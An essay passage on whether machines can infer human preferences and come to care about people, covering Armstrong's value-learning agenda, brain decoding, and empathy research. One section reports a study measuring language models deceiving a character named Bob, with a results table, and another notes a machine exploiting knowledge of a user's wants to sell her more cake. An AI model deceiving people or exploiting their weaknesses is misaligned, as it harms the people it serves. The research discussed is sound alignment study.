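The two programs that call act alike only in this hand, so they are easier to tell apart than the agents in the theorem. If Bob looked nervous and h₂ rose to 0.8, the money-seeker would still call, but the other program would fold.

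Two programs that played every hand the same way would be harder to tell apart. Suppose one computes a number x and calls if x is above 0.5, while the other computes 1 − x and calls if that is below 0.5. If each number is the program's estimate of its chance of winning, the first program is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. If 1 − x is instead the second program's estimate of its chance of losing, both are trying to win. The code shows which number each program computes, but not whether that number is an estimate of winning or of losing.

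### What makes a label right

Armstrong raises the same worry about h₂. Alice may think Bob is a bluffer, in which case a low h₂ means she expects him to have a poor hand. A program that folded on a low h₂ would then be folding in order to lose.

He suggests two kinds of evidence that h₂ estimates Alice's chance of winning. It might learn in the right direction, giving a lower value to a kind of behaviour after Bob behaves that way and turns out to have a good hand. Or it might also take Alice's cards as an input and rise when they are better. The test with Alice's cards separates the harder pair too. If x rises with better cards, 1 − x falls, so 1 − x looks like an estimate of her chance of losing and both programs are trying to win.

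But an agent can also be badly wrong about the world. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to one of four words: dolphin, New York, comet and lice. Alice's program has a map of how Bob associates words, and it picks New York. The map also becomes less accurate with every round. We could say that Alice is trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or that she has a good model of what he doesn't mean and is losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks the first description might be justified if the map belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, and if it clearly works as a word map in other contexts.

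This assumes that a part of a mind keeps its meaning from one context to another. That seems more modest than assuming that Ana's breakfasts show what she values, and it could also help separate her values from her mistakes. If the brain activity that follows a burnt finger also followed the evening cake, that would be some evidence that the cake was a mistake.

The degenerate explanations reappear at this level, however. Someone could label a small channel that only passes information along "preferences" and the rest of the brain "the planner", which recreates the indifferent pair. Armstrong proposes stricter requirements for what counts as a preference, for example that it change more slowly than beliefs do. One commenter asked what would happen if no part of an agent corresponded to preferences, so that observers had to compute them from many parts. Armstrong agreed that preferences are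 a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might be a natural category once they were well defined.

### Reading judgements of better and worse

Armstrong himself proposes looking for preferences in the mental models people use. When Ana imagines two ways an evening could go and judges one better, she has what he calls a *partial preference*. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the next step, which sorts these judgements by level, ranking wishes about what to want above ordinary wants, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function.

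At breakfast, Ana may picture the evening and judge that fruit would be better than cake, then judge the opposite at nine o'clock when she pictures the cake. She may also wish she didn't crave it. The procedure would start with this wish and count it against the craving, though Armstrong would still give the craving a small weight because he is reluctant to discard any preference entirely. Ranking wishes about wants above the wants themselves is a normative assumption, and someone who thought Ana's wish was only a scruple would reject that assumption.

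Many of these judgements are also vague. Armstrong gives the example "if someone is drowning, I should help them", provided that helping is easy. An AI would have to learn what counts as drowning and as helping, and treat the preference as strong in clear cases and weaker in borderline ones. The person who holds this judgement may also want credit for the rescue as well as the swimmer's survival. Armstrong would therefore have the AI enable that person to save the swimmer, and step in itself only if that failed.

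He has also suggested extracting the assumptions people use to interpret each other. If we learned how the flatmate interprets people, we could apply her method to both Ana and her neighbour, whereas learning Ana's values from her brain would leave us knowing nothing about her neighbour's.

The critic who had said he would reject an AI that relied on his current model of someone else objected that this doesn't make the problem easier. He argued that a brain also computes its method of interpreting people, so that method is as unidentifiable as the preferences. Armstrong conceded that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but didn't think either was impossible. Looking inside the brain provides evidence that the policy lacks, and he adds the normative assumption that the judgements in people's models match their actual preferences.

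The critic replied that someone must still decide which judgements belong to the person. When Ana imagines what her flatmate wants, her brain contains a small model of the flatmate, including the flatmate's likes and dislikes, which a scanner might attribute to Ana. Someone must also decide whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, although he thinks people's attitudes towards their own reflexes do. Despite these doubts, the critic said he was more optimistic about this approach to learning values than about any other.

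How much labelling the approach needs depends on how the brain is organised. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers label a few examples, such as anchoring as a bias, and an algorithm generalises from them to rough categories of preference, belief and bias. The algorithm can then use psychology papers and novels as information about people, rather than treating them only as more human behaviour.

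In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for this. The brain often reuses its parts. Moral feelings about purity, for example, draw on disgust. Anchoring may have more in common with a taste for chocolate than with hindsight bias. The algorithm would then make large errors wherever nobody had provided labels, even if it were more intelligent. The part of the brain that interprets other people might be just as hard to isolate. Language models' good judgement in familiar cases supports the optimistic scenario for text, but it is weak evidence about how separable the categories are in a brain.

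### What brain scans can show

The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would consider their models and data inadequate for this, and would expect them to remain so in ten years. Armstrong had suggested that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow in the brain, can show to some extent how the brain handles particular concepts. But he admitted that his appeals to neuroscience were mostly science fiction for now.

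Brain decoding has advanced since then, most visibly for language. In 2023, the neuroscientists Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fMRI to reconstruct the gist of stories people were hearing. Each person first had to listen to about 16 hours of stories in the scanner. A decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another, and people could defeat it by thinking about something else.

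Researchers have also found brain signals related to value. In a 2011 study, Ifat Levy and colleagues recorded brain activity while people simply looked at consumer goods, and used it to predict which ones they later chose. This is closer to what the flatmate needs, but better scanners may still not be enough. Tang's team could train their decoder because they knew which words each person had heard. Nobody has a similar record of what people really want, so Levy's team tested its predictions against later choices. A decoder that passed this test on Ana's evenings would predict that she eats the cake, whether or not eating it was a mistake.

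### Using a machine's own planner

Programmers could instead build a machine enough like a person that it could use itself as a model of one, as the flatmate does when she simulates Ana. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) tried a simple version in *Artificial Empathy*, with one program observing another. They trained an agent to collect food in a 15-by-15 grid, then used its networks as the starting point for modelling a different agent that headed for the lower-left edge. Penalties kept the new model close to the food-collector. The observer saw only the changing grid, which also contained a decoy that moved at random.

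After 35 episodes, the observer imitated the edge-seeking agent far better than a random walker would, and performed almost as well as the agent itself. But the observer and the agent had the same architecture, and Kuhn and colleagues haven't tested how performance falls as the two become less alike. They also measured only imitation, which doesn't require inferring the right reward function.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, each with a hidden energy level that produced an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. An agent learned from its own states which expression went with which energy level, then used this to infer its partner's energy level from its partner's expression. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same rule for turning energy into expressions. A computer that never gets tired couldn't learn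 to recognize tiredness this way, because it has no examples of its own to learn from.

### Would a similar machine care?

Understanding what Ana wants is different from wanting her to have it. Millidge (2023) argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that a machine with a mammal-like architecture might develop some concern for others without being separately designed to. A mammal can't experience every situation, so it learns to predict how rewarding a new one would be from its resemblance to familiar ones. Another animal's pain shares many features with its own, so its prediction about its own pain carries over to the other animal's.

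For example, suppose Ana's own pain activates two features in her brain, "pain" and "in my body", and has a value of −10. If she has learned only from her own pain, and learning has divided that value equally between the features, each has a weight of −5. Her flatmate's burnt finger activates only "pain", so Ana values it at −5, although it doesn't hurt her.

Millidge's theory predicts that observers empathise more with creatures that resemble them, and he cites research finding that people empathise less with more distantly related species. He also cites experiments in which rats declined to press a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat.

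In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes (2024) replies that learning would soon remove the spillover. Tofu and feta look alike, but adults who like one don't automatically like the other, because they have tasted both. In the same way, a person learns that eating tofu is filling and that watching a friend eat it isn't. In the example above, each time Ana sees a burnt finger and feels no pain of her own, she gets an error signal. The weights move towards 0 for "pain" and −10 for "in my body", until her flatmate's pain no longer matters to her.

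Adults do care about each other, so Byrnes thinks some specific evolved mechanism must be responsible. He accepts that thoughts about oneself and about others share neurons, and that such a mechanism might use this overlap. Millidge answered that people do become less sensitive with repeated exposure, and suggested that the brain sometimes turns the signal into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He also agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He still hopes that designers could use it as a starting point and train the machine to extend it.

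Byrnes's argument seems stronger, since Millidge's reply depends on the kind of extra mechanism that Byrnes says is necessary. But they agree on what matters most for inference. Both expect a capable learner to model other minds because this helps it predict what they will do, and both think it could do so without caring about them.

### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

Designers could also create the overlap deliberately. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "you" or "Bob" planned to steal something. They then adjusted each model so that the sentences in each pair produced more similar activity in one of its layers.

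To test the result, the researchers told each model that it and a burglar named Bob both wanted to steal an expensive object. Bob asked where the object was, and the researchers counted it as deception if the model sent him to the room with a cheap object. They also tried a treasure hunt that the training hadn't covered, and tested whether the model could still say where Bob believed an object was.

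| Model | Deceived Bob, before and after | Treasure hunt, before and after | Bob's belief correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 100% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect, so the training clearly did something the instruction didn't. But the experiment measured deception in short, similar stories, not whether the models cared about Bob, and telling a burglar where the valuables are doesn't obviously show concern for anyone.

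It also doesn't show that the training helps a model work out what people want. Bob and the model had the same goal in the main test, so a model that treated Bob as itself would have done well. Treating someone like Ana that way would be the false consensus mistake. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and how it represents its user's. This might make the model's goals more like the user's, but it might also make the model assume that the user shares its goals.

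In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) reports that small networks trained on a cooperative game developed units that responded both to the network's own distress and to a partner's. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because the work is a master's dissertation on one simple game in which energy loss stood for distress.

### Knowing what someone needs without helping

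Yoshida and Man tested knowledge and concern separately. In their simplest game, one agent could either eat food or pass it to a partner that had no other source of food. An agent that could see when its partner was hungry, but had a stake only in its own energy, rarely passed food. The agent shared often when Yoshida and Man added half of its partner's need to its own. If it could also see the partner's state, it learned to pass food mainly when the partner was hungry.

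The selfish agent's behaviour isn't surprising, because passing food did nothing for its own energy. But the comparison still shows that concern made the agent share and knowledge let it share at the right time.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its agents predict what a partner will do, and they weight the partner's payoff by λ and their own by 1 − λ. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

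Suppose an agent is certain that its partner will cooperate. Over a single round, cooperating is worth 3 to it whatever λ is, and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so it does better by cooperating only if λ is above 0.4. An agent with a λ of 0 would defect, however accurate its prediction. In the full simulations, too, learning about the partner didn't produce cooperation when λ was 0. But less caring partners could easily exploit agents with a high λ.

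In the flatmate example, this means a machine could be excellent at inferring that Ana wants to be healthy and use that knowledge to sell her more cake. The recommender system that learned its users' weaknesses did much the same.

### Similar to people, or only well informed about them?

A machine can account for human weaknesses without sharing them. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, observers learned a lot from short-sighted agents without being short-sighted, because the researchers had told them how those agents erred. A machine that erred in the same ways as Ana wouldn't need this information, but one that resembled her only partly might be confidently wrong wherever its errors differed from hers.

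Similarity may also make learning faster. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that, in a task that involved choosing between morally relevant actions, models learned human values more safely and efficiently when their internal representations were more like people's. But *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found that models with either high or low similarity to people learned better from a few examples than models in between. That study didn't test value learning, but it suggests that making a model a little more human-like doesn't always improve it.

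Suppose engineers could build an exact copy of Ana's brain, with every craving and regret included. The flatmate could then ask the copy whether to stop buying cake. It would probably say yes at breakfast, but it might ask for cake if she put the question to it at nine in the evening.
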